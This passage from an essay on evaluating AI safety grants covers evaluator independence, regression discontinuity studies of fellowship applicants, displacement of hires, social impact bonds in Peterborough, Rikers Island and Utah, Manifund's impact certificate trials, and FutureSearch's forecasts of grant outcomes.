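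Some evaluators would come from grantee organisations. If 20 organisations each supplied one evaluator and were each assigned one from another organisation at random, the chance that at least two would check each other is about 40%. The managers could redraw when that happened, but they couldn't stop evaluators from considering that the organisation they check this year might check theirs next year.

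Assigning evaluators by lot would also remove less temptation than it did in Gujarat. There, E was mostly repeat business, which a factory couldn't offer if it couldn't choose its auditor. An AI safety evaluator might hope for a job, a reference or an invitation to collaborate, which a grantee can offer however the pool picks its evaluators. Suppose an evaluator expects $20,000 in future fees from the pool, and a lenient report adds a one-in-ten chance of a job worth an extra $100,000. Then V is $20,000 and E is $10,000, so an evaluator who cared only about money would be honest only if the chance of being caught were at least 50%. Repeating a fifth of the checks would give a much lower chance than that. Most people care about more than money, but friendship and loyalty to the cause would also encourage leniency.

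The pool could reduce E by leaving the factual checks to outsiders, such as university survey teams or firms that verify job applicants' histories. In Gujarat, engineering colleges did the backchecks. They audited a different class of factory, so they weren't competing for the same clients. The insiders who judge whether the jobs count as safety work could read descriptions that omit the names of the fellows and the programme. This would help less with distinctive jobs, because the few people who can judge a project on hidden backdoors may well recognise whose it is.

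A pool also doesn't make evaluators independent of the funders. If Coefficient Giving supplied most of the money, an evaluator might hesitate to report that one of Coefficient's largest grants was based on inflated figures. Funders could commit several years of funding in advance and let the pool publish every result, including failed checks, as Transparency International U.S. recommends for carbon offsets.

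The funders would also have to agree beforehand on the consequences of a failed check, since Gujarat's factories cleaned up mainly where the regulator was likely to act. A grantee that failed might have to correct its published figure and accept a check of the full list before its next grant. If its funders renewed the grant regardless, it would suffer little more than embarrassment.

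## Using rejected applicants as a comparison group

If an evaluator from the pool confirmed that 45 of a fellowship's 60 fellows work in AI safety, its funders still wouldn't know how many of the 60 would work in the field without the fellowship. Somebody could estimate that number by tracking the rejected applicants.

Comparing all the fellows with all the rejected applicants would be misleading, because the programme chose the fellows for being better. But the lowest-ranked fellow and the highest-ranked rejected applicant may hardly differ. Evaluators using a method called regression discontinuity therefore look at applicants on either side of the cutoff, and treat a sudden jump in later outcomes at the cutoff as the effect of getting in.

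### A jump at the cutoff

Suppose a fellowship scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone who scores 80 or more. Eighteen months later, someone checks which applicants work in AI safety. Applicants with higher scores are more likely to work in the field, with or without the fellowship. Assume that without it, the percentage working in AI safety would be the score minus 40 (so 15% of people who scored 55, and 40% of people who scored 80), and that attending adds 20 percentage points.

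| Applicants compared | Admitted | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them (average scores 88 and 55) | 68% | 15% | 53 points |
| Those who scored 80–84 and 75–79 | 62% | 37% | 25 points |
| Both trends extended to a score of 80 | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

The bottom row is the regression discontinuity estimate. To get it, the evaluator fits

share in AI safety = a + b × (score − 80) + t × admitted

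where "admitted" is 1 for fellows and 0 for everyone else. In this example a is 40%, b is one percentage point for each point of score, and t, the jump, is 20 points. The middle row is a plain near-miss comparison, which is cruder but only 5 points out.

The jump measures the programme's effect only if nothing else changes at 80 and nobody can adjust scores to get favoured applicants over the cutoff. If a selector moves friends from 79 to 81, the people just above the cutoff will differ from those just below it. An evaluator can check for this by looking for unusually many applicants just above the cutoff, and by comparing the two groups' age, education and experience when they applied.

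### Dutch grants and Chilean start-ups

The closest precedent for a fellowship is a grant for young scientists. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied a Dutch scheme that ranks recent PhDs and gives €250,000 to each applicant above a fixed cutoff. They compared the winners closest to the cutoff with the rejected applicants closest to it.

| Later outcome | Just below the line | Just above the line |
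|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Within eight years the narrow winners had also raised about €180,000 more than the narrow losers, not counting the original grant. Applicants at other neighbouring ranks didn't differ like this, as one would expect if the grant caused the gap. But publications and citations did not jump at the funding line. An evaluator would therefore have found the scheme very effective or found no effect, depending on whether they measured later funding or papers.

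Most of the narrow losers hadn't left research or the country, but many had stopped applying. Some of the gap between winners and losers may therefore be harm done by the rejection. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, an essay on selection in the field, opens with examples of people who gave up on AI safety after programmes such as MATS turned them down. If a fellowship raises a near-miss applicant's chance of a safety job from 40% to 60%, but rejection lowers it to 35%, the measured effect will be 25 points when the fellowship adds only 20.

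The Dutch result may also be unusually large. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis on nearly 110,000 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Across all applicants, 26% of those who won an early grant won a later one, compared with 15% of those who didn't. Near the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%. Most of the 11-point gap was therefore a selection effect, and chance could explain the rest. The Research on Research Institute, which ran the project, suggests doing more to encourage scientists who narrowly miss out (*Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’*).

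Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2017), in *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance*, applied the method to Start-Up Chile, a government programme that gives young companies about $40,000 and six months of shared office space. The programme had 3,258 applicants over seven rounds, with about 100 places in most rounds. Outside judges scored the applications, and applicants didn't know their rank. Some winners declined and officials preferred certain kinds of company, so ranking above the cutoff raised a company's chance of taking part by only about 16 percentage points.

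In such cases the evaluator divides the jump in outcomes by the jump in participation. If survival rose by 2 points at the line and participation by 0.16, the effect on companies that took part because of their rank would be 2 / 0.16 = 12.5 points. In fact, Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee found no evidence that the money and office space helped on their own. Companies that also won a place in a small "school", with monthly coaching and introductions, raised about three times as much capital and had twice as many employees. That result depends on only 59 companies in the school, and Leatherbee sat on the programme's advisory board at the time.

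Their way of collecting outcomes is useful for AI safety. The programme hadn't tracked the companies it rejected, and most applicants weren't in standard business records, so the researchers looked up every applicant on Facebook, LinkedIn and a start-up database. They also ran two surveys. Only 9% of applicants answered the first, while 72% of participants answered the second, which went only to participants. A fellowship that surveys people it rejected should expect a similarly low response rate.

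### How a study of fellowships would work

The specialist who audited the 17 talent programmes proposed doing this with their applicants. The programmes already store application scores, so the study could start with past rounds. A researcher would use the scores to pick out the people on either side of the line and find out what they are doing now.

The main outcome would be full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the decision, and the secondary outcome would be publications. Information on both is mostly public, so the study wouldn't need a survey. Former fellows have more reason than rejected applicants to put "AI safety" on their LinkedIn profiles, so the researcher should go by the employer and the job description.

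Before anyone sees the data, the researcher would publish a dated plan that specifies which outcomes to measure, how to define them and how to analyze them. Suppose 48 of 100 fellows do work that everyone would call safety work, and another 12 have unclear roles at AI companies. Among 100 near-miss applicants, the numbers are 40 and 4. The fellowship adds 8 percentage points under a strict definition of safety work and 16 under a loose one that includes the unclear roles. Someone who has seen both figures can easily find reasons to prefer the loose definition.

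A plan doesn't help if the study is never published. In the discussion of the audit, one commenter pointed out that a programme could run the analysis privately and share it only if the result was good. Funders could prevent this by making publication a condition of the grant before the study starts.

Someone who doesn't know which applicants became fellows would then classify the jobs. Applicants gave their details to get a place, so the programme also needs their permission to use them for research, or a written assessment that the research is a legitimate use of the data. The researcher would see codes instead of names and would not report on individuals. In future rounds, a tick-box on the application form would be enough to get permission.

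The plan also has to cover near-miss applicants who are accepted elsewhere. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) compared 408 winners of British medical research awards with 406 rejected finalists, weighting the groups to match on things like age and earlier funding. As in the Dutch study, winners raised more money afterwards and published no more overall. But the comparison excluded 45 other rejected finalists who had won an award from another funder.

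In a fellowship study, leaving out rejected applicants who joined another fellowship would make the programme look more effective. Suppose 60% of fellows and 40 of 100 near-miss applicants end up working in AI safety, a gap of 20 points. If 20 of those applicants joined another fellowship, and 14 of the 20 work in AI safety, excluding them lowers the applicants' share to 26 of 80, or 32.5%, and widens the gap to 27.5 points. A funder deciding whether to pay for this fellowship when others exist needs the comparison that includes those 20.

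Some near-miss applicants will also get into the same programme later. Of about 2,200 applicants to MATS's summer 2026 round, 569 had applied before, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* The researcher can group people by their first decision and then correct the gap, as in Chile. If a quarter of the near-miss group gets in later and this lifts the group's share from 40% to 45%, the gap shrinks to 15 points. Dividing that gap by the 0.75 difference in participation gives 20 points again.

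### Are people near the cutoff really alike?

The method only works if scores can't separate one borderline applicant from the next. The essay on noisy evaluations describes a small test in which a senior safety researcher listed 60 junior people, all already interested in AI safety, and rated how promising each had seemed at an early meeting and how promising they seemed now. On a ten-point scale, the average change was 0.05, with a standard deviation of 1.37. The two people who now looked best had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

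If changes of that size are independent and follow a bell curve, the weaker-looking of two people will turn out better about 40% of the time when they are half a point apart, and about 30% of the time when they are a whole point apart. The researcher guessed the early ratings from memory, knowing how the careers had gone, and warned against taking the exercise too seriously. The ratings were also based on impressions from conversations, which may be noisier than a formal application.

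MATS has better data. Its *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* used applications from three rounds to predict mentors' ratings of fellows. The applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, and staff concluded that ranking people within the top fifth was "largely guesswork". MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that a coding test had helped predict who got in, but not how mentors later rated them. Only people who got in have mentor ratings, and they resemble one another more than applicants do overall, which would weaken any link between applications and ratings. Still, this is reasonably good evidence that the people just below the line make a fair comparison group.

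A harder problem is finding the right cutoff. MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* describes how about 600 of the 2,200 applicants passed a central score cutoff, after which mentors ranked the people they wanted and MATS made about 120 offers. Applicants who barely passed the central cutoff rarely got an offer, so a jump in outcomes there would reveal almost nothing about the fellowship. The useful cutoffs are in the mentors' own lists. Mentors ranked 189 people in total, so they wanted up to about 70 who got no offer. These are the near-miss applicants to follow, but there are many short lists, each with its own cutoff, so a researcher would have to compare people within each list.

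### How many people it would take

With the outcome "works in AI safety, yes or no", the number of people a simple comparison needs in each group is

n = (1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true shares in the two groups and p is their average. The 1.96 holds the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 60% against 40%, the top line comes to about 3.88 and the bottom to 0.04, so n is 97. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

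| True shares | Per group, simple comparison | Per group, regression discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 97 | about 390 |
| 70% and 60% | 356 | about 1,420 |

Regression discontinuity needs more people than a randomized trial because the score determines who is admitted, which makes the effect of admission harder to separate from the effect of the score. The required sample is larger by a factor of 1 / (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between score and admission. If applicants' scores are spread evenly on both sides of the cutoff, r² is 0.75 and the factor is 4.

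If half of MATS's 120 fellows have a close match among the applicants who narrowly missed out, each round gives 60 people per group. MATS would then need two rounds to detect a 20-point effect with a simple comparison, and six to detect a 10-point effect. A single round would have about a one-in-five chance of detecting the 10-point effect, and if it missed the effect, readers might well take that as proof that the fellowship doesn't work. LASR, with 12 to 16 people at a time, would need about 14 rounds even for the 20-point effect.

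Programmes would therefore have to pool their data. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of hiring in the field, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from research fellowships in 2026. If half of them had a close match, one year of data would be more than enough for the simple comparison, and two years would be enough for the discontinuity design. Since a score of 80 means different things at different programmes, the researcher would compare each programme's fellows only with that programme's near-miss applicants, then average the differences across programmes.

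Pooling produces an average, which could hide a weak programme. It also requires a way to identify people who narrowly missed a place at MATS and were fellows at LASR. Confidentiality looks manageable. In the project that Traag and colleagues describe, each funder ran the same software on its own files and shared only totals and averages for each applicant, through a secure platform.

### The best fellows and the last ones in

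A person who selects applicants for ML4Good's camps objected that the camps exist mainly for their best participants. In a group of 15, the top three often seem to have more impact than the other 12 combined. A study of applicants near the admission cutoff would miss the top participants, since nobody like them gets rejected.

The auditor replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to have entered the field anyway. Suppose each of the top three does 10 units of good and each of the other 12 does 2, for totals of 30 and 24. If the top three would have done 90% of their good without the camp and the others half of theirs, the camp adds 3 units through the top three and 12 through the rest. If the top three would also have done only half, the camp adds 15 units through them and 12 through the rest. The near-miss study can't show which case is true, but it does show whether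 a programme should take 70 people next year instead of 60, a question funders often face.

A programme could also learn about its strongest applicants by admitting people by lottery. Some commenters on the audit urged MATS to randomise one round among its best applicants. They argued that if the ranking is mostly noise, a lottery with published rules is as fair as the current system. MATS staff opposed the idea because their mentors are volunteers, and the best of them only want to work with the best applicants. Good mentors are scarcer than good fellows, and MATS staff think there may be only a few years until AI matches people in every area, so a weaker round would be a serious loss.

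That is a good argument against drawing lots for every place, but a weaker one against drawing lots for the last few. In each round, mentors could name two people they would be happy to supervise for each of the final 30 places, and MATS could toss a coin to choose between them. After four rounds there would be 120 people in each group, enough to detect a 20-point effect, for which the discontinuity design needs about 390. Mentors may notice things in interviews that don't show up in the application data, so tossing a coin could still lead to somewhat worse choices. A lottery for the last places would again not measure the effect on the strongest applicants.

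MATS staff also said that the fellowship's most important results, such as new organisations, take 6 to 18 months to appear. The delay is a drawback for a lottery that starts now, but hardly for a study of past applicants, because anyone MATS turned down in 2024 has already had 18 months. By May 2026 MATS had compiled applications, mentor ratings and alumni publications from five rounds for its review of selection (MATS, 2026).

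Quicker measures look unpromising. Reviewers score a research plan that fellows write during the programme, but in MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, those scores had almost no correlation with whether fellows later published (between −0.03 and 0.08 in three rounds).

The study should also record when each person started their first safety job, because a programme that mainly helps people find one sooner can look useless if the study checks late. If 60% of fellows have such a job after a year and the near-miss group reaches 60% a year later, a check at 18 months will find a gap that is gone by three years.

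### When somebody else would have taken the job

Even a large and careful study of this kind could credit a fellowship with jobs that it only moved from one person to another. Suppose 100 fellows and 100 near-miss applicants compete for the same 100 junior AI safety posts. Without the fellowship, 50 people from each group would get one. With it, 60 fellows and 40 near-miss applicants do. The study would find a jump of 20 percentage points and count 20 extra placements, but 100 people get posts either way. The jump is twice the fellows' gain of 10 points because it includes the near-miss applicants' loss of 10.

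What the field gains depends on who would otherwise have been hired:

gain = extra placements × (1 − s)

Here s is the replacement's quality as a fraction of the fellow's. If s is 1, 20 extra placements are worth 20 × (1 − 1) = 0 researchers. If s is 0.9, they are worth two. They are worth all 20 only if the posts would otherwise have stayed empty.

Junior research posts probably belong nearer the zero end. Many fellowships accept under 3% of applicants, so employers have plenty of capable people to choose from. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, a forum post about the results, reports that organisations are extremely selective because they are short of senior researchers who can supervise juniors. If supervision limits hiring, training another junior mostly changes who gets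 the post.

Employers could help estimate how much extra placements add to the field. When they hire a fellow, someone could ask them who else was on the final list and what they would have done if the fellow hadn't applied. Suppose that for 20 extra placements, 12 managers had an equally good candidate, 5 would have hired someone 80% as productive and 3 would have left the post empty for a year. In the first year the field gains 12 × 0 + 5 × 0.2 + 3 × 1 = 4 researcher-years, not 20. Managers may overrate the person they chose, so it would help to check their answers against how long similar posts stay open.

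This arithmetic covers only people who fill existing posts. Fellows who start an organisation or become senior enough to supervise others create new posts. Evaluators should count these cases separately from placements, and they are rare enough to examine one by one.

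## Paying for results after they are verified

A funder who distrusts impact claims can withhold payment until someone has verified the result. Governments have done this since 2010 with social impact bonds. Private investors pay for a service, such as help for people leaving prison, and an evaluator measures what it achieved. The government repays the investors, with a return, only if the result meets a target in the contract.

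A charity funded by grants can gain by exaggerating its results because funders rarely check them. Under an impact bond somebody always checks, so the temptation to exaggerate arises when the contract is written. Its drafters must decide how to estimate what would have happened without the service, and an estimate that favors the service can make almost any service look successful.

### Peterborough, Rikers Island and Utah

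| | Peterborough prison, England | Rikers Island jail, New York | Preschools around Salt Lake City, Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of what would have happened anyway | Results of similar men leaving other prisons | Results of similar teenagers in earlier years | An assumption that 95% of children with very low test scores would need special education |
| Condition for payment | 7.5% fewer reconvictions | 10% fewer days back in jail | Each year a low-scoring child stayed out of special education |
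| Measured result | 9.0% fewer | 5.1% more, possibly by chance | 109 of 110 children stayed out in the first year |
| Payment to investors | Their money plus about 3% a year | Nothing from the city | About $270,000 for that year |

The Peterborough bond, the world's first social impact bond, paid for caseworkers and volunteers to support men who had served prison sentences of under a year. Evaluators matched each man with ten others of similar age and criminal record who had left other prisons. The first group of about 1,000 men had 142 reconvictions per 100 men, against 155 in the comparison group, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Peterborough Social Impact Bond Reduces Reoffending by 8.4 percent*. The second group had 9.7% fewer reconvictions than its comparison group, and the combined reduction of 9.0% triggered the payment, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Social Impact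 Bond Payment by Results Pilot at HMP Peterborough*.

Two researchers later failed to reproduce the first group's result. *HMP Peterborough Social Impact Bond* (Dorsett, 2017) reports that they found a reduction of 2.6% instead of 8.4%, though chance could explain the gap. If the ministry had used the lower figure, the average for both groups would have been about 6.2%, and the investors would have missed the target. The second group's result also varied in Dorsett's re-analysis. The reduction was 6.7% or 12.7%, depending on whether the group included every man released from Peterborough in the period or only those whose first release was from there.

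These figures imply a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points for the two groups combined. A service that really cut reconvictions by 5% would trigger payment about one time in four, and one that cut them by 10% would fail to trigger it about as often. Pioneers Post's *Peterborough social impact bond investors see 3% interest* (2017) notes that the evaluation also couldn't show whether the bond worked better than ordinary funding, because no other site offered a similar service funded differently.

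At Rikers Island, the bond paid for therapy meant to improve the decisions of 16- to 18-year-olds in the jail. The evaluator, the Vera Institute of Justice, first tried to assign teenagers at random to housing units with or without the therapy, but the jail moved about 40% of them to other units. Parsons, Weiss and Wei (2016), in *Impact Evaluation of the Adolescent Behavioral Learning Experience (ABLE) Program*, describe what the institute did instead. It compared teenagers who entered the jail in 2013 with similar ones from 2006 to 2010, before the therapy began. The 2013 group spent an average of 37.2 days back in jail in the year after release, and the earlier group 32.8. But jail time had also risen by 8% among 19-year-olds, who never got the therapy, so the fair comparison was

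32.8 × 1.08 ≈ 35.4 days

The 2013 group still spent about 5% longer in jail than that, though the difference could be due to chance. The city owed the investors nothing, and the programme ended in August 2015. The adjustment protects both sides. If jail time had fallen by 12% among all young people in the city, a plain before-and-after comparison would have attributed the fall to the therapy, and the city would have paid the investors for it.

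A charity bore most of the loss. Goldman Sachs had invested $7.2 million, but Bloomberg Philanthropies had guaranteed $6 million of it, according to Spencer (2018), *Wall Street sees preschool as an investment opportunity when local governments don’t*. That left the bank with $1.2 million of its own money at risk.

### The Utah baseline

In Utah, Goldman Sachs and the investor J.B. Pritzker paid for preschool places for poor three- and four-year-olds. Each child took a vocabulary test, and the contract treated those who scored 70 or less, a level that only about 3% of American children fall to, as very likely to need special education. For each school year that such a child stayed out of it, the investors received 95% of the extra money the state pays for a special education pupil. For the first group of children the state's extra payment was $2,607, so the first year's bill was

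109 × 0.95 × $2,607 ≈ $270,000

Early-education experts doubted that the preschools had kept 109 children out of special education. They said that most programmes cut the number of children who need it by 10 to 20%, and better-funded ones by 50% at best, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Researchers Question Success of Utah Social-Impact Bond* (2015). Clive Belfield, an economist, said that Goldman had "either performed a miracle, or these kids weren't in line for special education". One child in the Utah preschools did need special education. If the preschools had cut the number by 50%, about two children would have needed it otherwise, so the preschools kept one child out, which is worth about $2,500 at the contract's price.

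The contract also excluded some of the children most likely to reduce the investors' payment. Dubno, Innocenti and Terpstra explain in *Investing in Our Future* that a child whom staff found to need special education stayed in the preschool but left the group used to determine payment. Innocenti helped design the financial model and then served as the independent evaluator, so the bond had much the same problem as a fund that picks its own verifier.

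Dubno and colleagues say that a proper comparison group was impossible because the state couldn't identify which children had never been to preschool. They point to a study in which 74% of children with similarly low scores on another language test later needed special education. That is less than the 95% in the contract but far more than in Utah. But from third to sixth grade, the low scorers in Utah entered special education about as often as poor children across the state. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether preschool had brought the most vulnerable children up to the average or the test had picked out many children who were never at special risk.

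The bond paid for 2,681 children to attend preschool in a state that had been reluctant to fund it, and Utah has since put its own money into preschools. That may be a good reason to have signed the contract, but it doesn't show that the payments matched the benefit. On the second and third groups of children, the investors reached the legal cap on their return, about 7.2%, before the children had finished sixth grade.

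A funder who paid an AI safety fellowship by results could make Utah's mistake. Suppose it offered $40,000 for every safety job beyond a baseline of 10, and the fellowship placed 45 fellows, 30 of whom would have got safety jobs anyway. The funder would pay for 35 jobs, or $1.4 million, although the fellowship caused only 15, which would come to $600,000 at the same rate. An auditor who confirmed all 45 jobs wouldn't find the error. To avoid it, the funder would have to base the baseline on how many near-miss applicants got safety jobs, and define a safety job before the fellowship began.

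### Prizes and impact certificates

The nearest equivalents in AI safety pay for work that has already proved useful, usually without a contract that sets a target. Prizes go to the best entries in a competition, and retroactive funding goes to finished projects that a funder judges to have done good. With impact certificates, a founder raises money for a project beforehand by selling investors shares in the credit for it, and a funder later buys the shares of projects that went well. If an investor pays $1,000 for half of a project's shares and the funder later values the whole project at $10,000, the investor receives $5,000. If the project fails, the investor loses the $1,000. Supporters hope that funders will judge finished work more accurately than proposals, and that investors with good judgement will earn more money to invest.

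The crowdfunding platform Manifund was founded to make such markets work. Its first trial, run in 2023 with Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, funded forecasting projects. Investors put $33,220 into 18 projects. About six months later, five judges valued the results at a total of $21,125, using the median of their valuations for each project, and only one project had made its investors a profit. The organisers then raised their offers for two projects they especially liked, which brought the total to $31,125 and the number of profitable projects to three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini Grants Results*.

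Although the work was largely done, the judges still had to guess what would have happened without it. The most profitable project taught classes on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland. One investor had bought all of it for $300, and the judges valued it at $7,500. Alexander also sketched a calculation that valued it at $100,000, assuming that nine students became committed to the community and that half of them would have found it anyway. One judge recommended $50,000 for an unfinished market for funding journalism in India, while the median recommendation was $1,000. The investors also did not predict the judges' valuations well. They put the most money, $8,000, into a project that the judges saw little need for, and nothing into a news site that the judges valued at $6,000. Alexander rated the trial four out of ten.

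Later trials had trouble finding investors. Manifund paid $16,000 to 12 projects connected with Manifold, a prediction market site, but the best of them had raised no money beforehand, so a simple prize would have worked as well, according to *Manifund Q1 Retro*. An essay competition attracted no investors. In 2024 Manifund opened a market for projects that had applied to the blog's grants round but not received a grant. Astral Codex Ten reported that about 140 applicants were interested and eligible, but at first only 44 completed the paperwork. Investors put about $50,000 into 12 projects. Roughly a third of that was a donor's money, invested by 24 volunteers who mostly had $500 each. Manifund wrote that it still hadn't found a case where certificates "led to better funding decisions".

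These trials were small, and few of the projects were about AI safety, so they are weak evidence about a market backed by a large grantmaker. One of Manifund's founders makes that argument in the 2026 essay *What happened to impact markets*, while accepting that the plan to prove the idea through small tests "didn't pan out" because such markets are too much trouble at that size. The founder still considers them the best way to coordinate philanthropy at scale. Manifund now plans to start with demonstrations that use pretend money and to publish its valuations.

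One of its valuations shows how much the result depends on the measure used. Manifund's grants supplied $143,000 of the roughly $600,000 that Timaeus, an AI safety research group, raised in 2023. Researchers from Timaeus later helped found Resolution, a larger nonprofit that received $160 million. *When you donate can matter more than where* credits Timaeus with 20% of that sum and concludes that Manifund's stake grew 53-fold, to $7.6 million. If Timaeus deserved 10% of the credit, the stake would have grown about 27-fold, and at 50% about 133-fold. All of these figures measure how much money a later funder was willing to give, which may not reflect research output. The Dutch early-career grants, for example, led to more money without more papers.

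### Forecasting who will use the work

Anyone who pays for results needs a test of success that an outsider can apply. FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*, published in August 2026, uses one to forecast the results of 18 AI safety proposals. A project succeeds if, by the end of 2028, a named outsider takes a costly action, on the public record, that relies on the project's new work. Passing citations and social media attention don't count. The company's AI considered no donation, a partial donation and a full donation, and it allowed for other donors stepping in. The 54 forecasts cost $57.

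To pass the test, ControlAI, which campaigns for politicians to act on the risks of advanced AI, needs 250 parliamentarians' names on its public statements by the end of 2028. FutureSearch forecasts that a $250,000 donation would raise its chance from 39% to 54%, and that the full $1 million would raise it to 70%. ControlAI claimed at least 155 supporters, with more than 125 in the UK and more than 30 in Canada. FutureSearch counted only 120 to 130, because the test excluded members of regional legislatures and required each person's own name. The Canadian total relied on a joint endorsement by the Bloc Québécois's 22 members. ControlAI's figure may be right by its own definition, but it needs more than four new names a month if it starts from 125, compared with about three if it starts from 155.

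Transluce, which builds tools for studying AI systems, would pass if two leading AI companies or government safety institutes documented using its tools in official evaluations. The forecast chance of passing was 21% with no donation and 31% with the full $1.96 million. Transluce says that many organisations use Docent, its tool for analysing records of what AI models do. Anthropic mentioned Docent in its safety report on Claude 4, but FutureSearch found no mention of Transluce's tools in the main safety reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have published since. Transluce's claim could still be true, because companies rarely name the tools they use.

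Checking also showed that Timaeus's proposal was out of date. It was from 2024, before Timaeus's researchers joined Resolution, which helps explain why the forecaster thought a donation would raise its chances by only three points.

FutureSearch gave an ordinary AI agent the same questions about three proposals. The agent accepted ControlAI's numbers and put ControlAI's chance without a donation at 55%. It also treated an evaluation of the campaign as independent, although a disclaimer at the top disclosed an overlap between its authors and ControlAI's staff. But the agent found good news about another group, the GPAI Policy Lab, that FutureSearch had missed, and gave the group a 28% chance, compared with FutureSearch's 11%. FutureSearch, which sells its forecaster, reports that the forecaster beats the leading agents on thousands of other questions.

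Nobody can score the forecasts before the end of 2028, and even then donors will learn little from the score about what matters most to them, which is how much a donation raises the chance of success. If nobody gives ControlAI the $1 million, the outcome will test the 39% forecast without the money but not the 70% forecast with it, so nobody will ever observe the 31-point difference. The total number of successes won't help much either. The forecasts imply about six successes among the 18 proposals with no donations, and between eight and nine if donors met every request in full. But if the outcomes are independent, anything from three to nine would be unsurprising even with no donations.

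### Who can wait until 2028

A funder could pay groups once they pass FutureSearch's test, but most small groups couldn't wait for the money. Suppose a research group needs $200,000 a year for two years and has a 40% chance of passing. An investor who covered those costs would need $400,000 / 0.4 = $1 million on success to break even, or about $1.16 million to earn 10% a year. With a 40% chance of paying $1.16 million, the funder would spend about $460,000 on average, not much more than a $400,000 grant. But the group would still need somebody to put up the $400,000 first. AI Safety Camp was already short of money and could not have kept going on a promise of payment in 2028.

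Manifund's trials suggest that few people would invest, and even Goldman Sachs wanted a charity to carry most of the risk at Rikers Island. The Manifund founder's essay suggests that more projects should set up as companies, with small funders buying shares and large ones paying prizes for good work. A grantmaker could more simply pay a group's running costs in advance and add a bonus for verified results. The bonus would have to be small enough for the group to survive without it.

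Circumstances also change during long contracts. The Peterborough bond was due to run until 2017, but a national reform introduced supervision for all prisoners on short sentences, and the Ministry of Justice paid an ordinary fee for the third group's support. An AI safety contract signed today could easily last longer than the problem it was meant to solve.

### What a public test rewards

A test based on public uptake favours work that people talk about. If five AI companies used Docent every day and none of them wrote about it, Transluce would fail the test. FutureSearch expects a donation to help Transluce mainly by paying for efforts to get companies to disclose more about their evaluations. More disclosure may be valuable in itself, but much of the ten-point gain would then come from better records of the tool's use rather than more use. An evaluator who could ask engineers in confidence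 would get a better answer, though the public would have to trust the evaluator.

ControlAI could reach 250 names fastest by signing up the politicians who are easiest to persuade, regardless of their influence over AI policy. Some useful work would never pass such a test, such as a study that persuades a lab to quietly drop a bad idea. FutureSearch left out proposals that didn't suit its question, including community spaces and public awareness projects, and it doesn't equate uptake with impact. The BBQ benchmark would probably have passed such a test, even though the part that Google DeepMind adopted was a poor measure of safety.

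Paying only for successes also ignores harm. Suppose a project is 45% likely to do good and 55% likely to do an equal amount of harm. If a funder pays $100,000 for the good outcome and nothing for the bad one, the expected payment is $45,000, so an investor could expect to profit by putting in $30,000. A funder could refuse to reward projects that were a bad bet from the start, but its judges would then have to estimate the original odds, and paying afterwards was meant to spare them that kind of guess.
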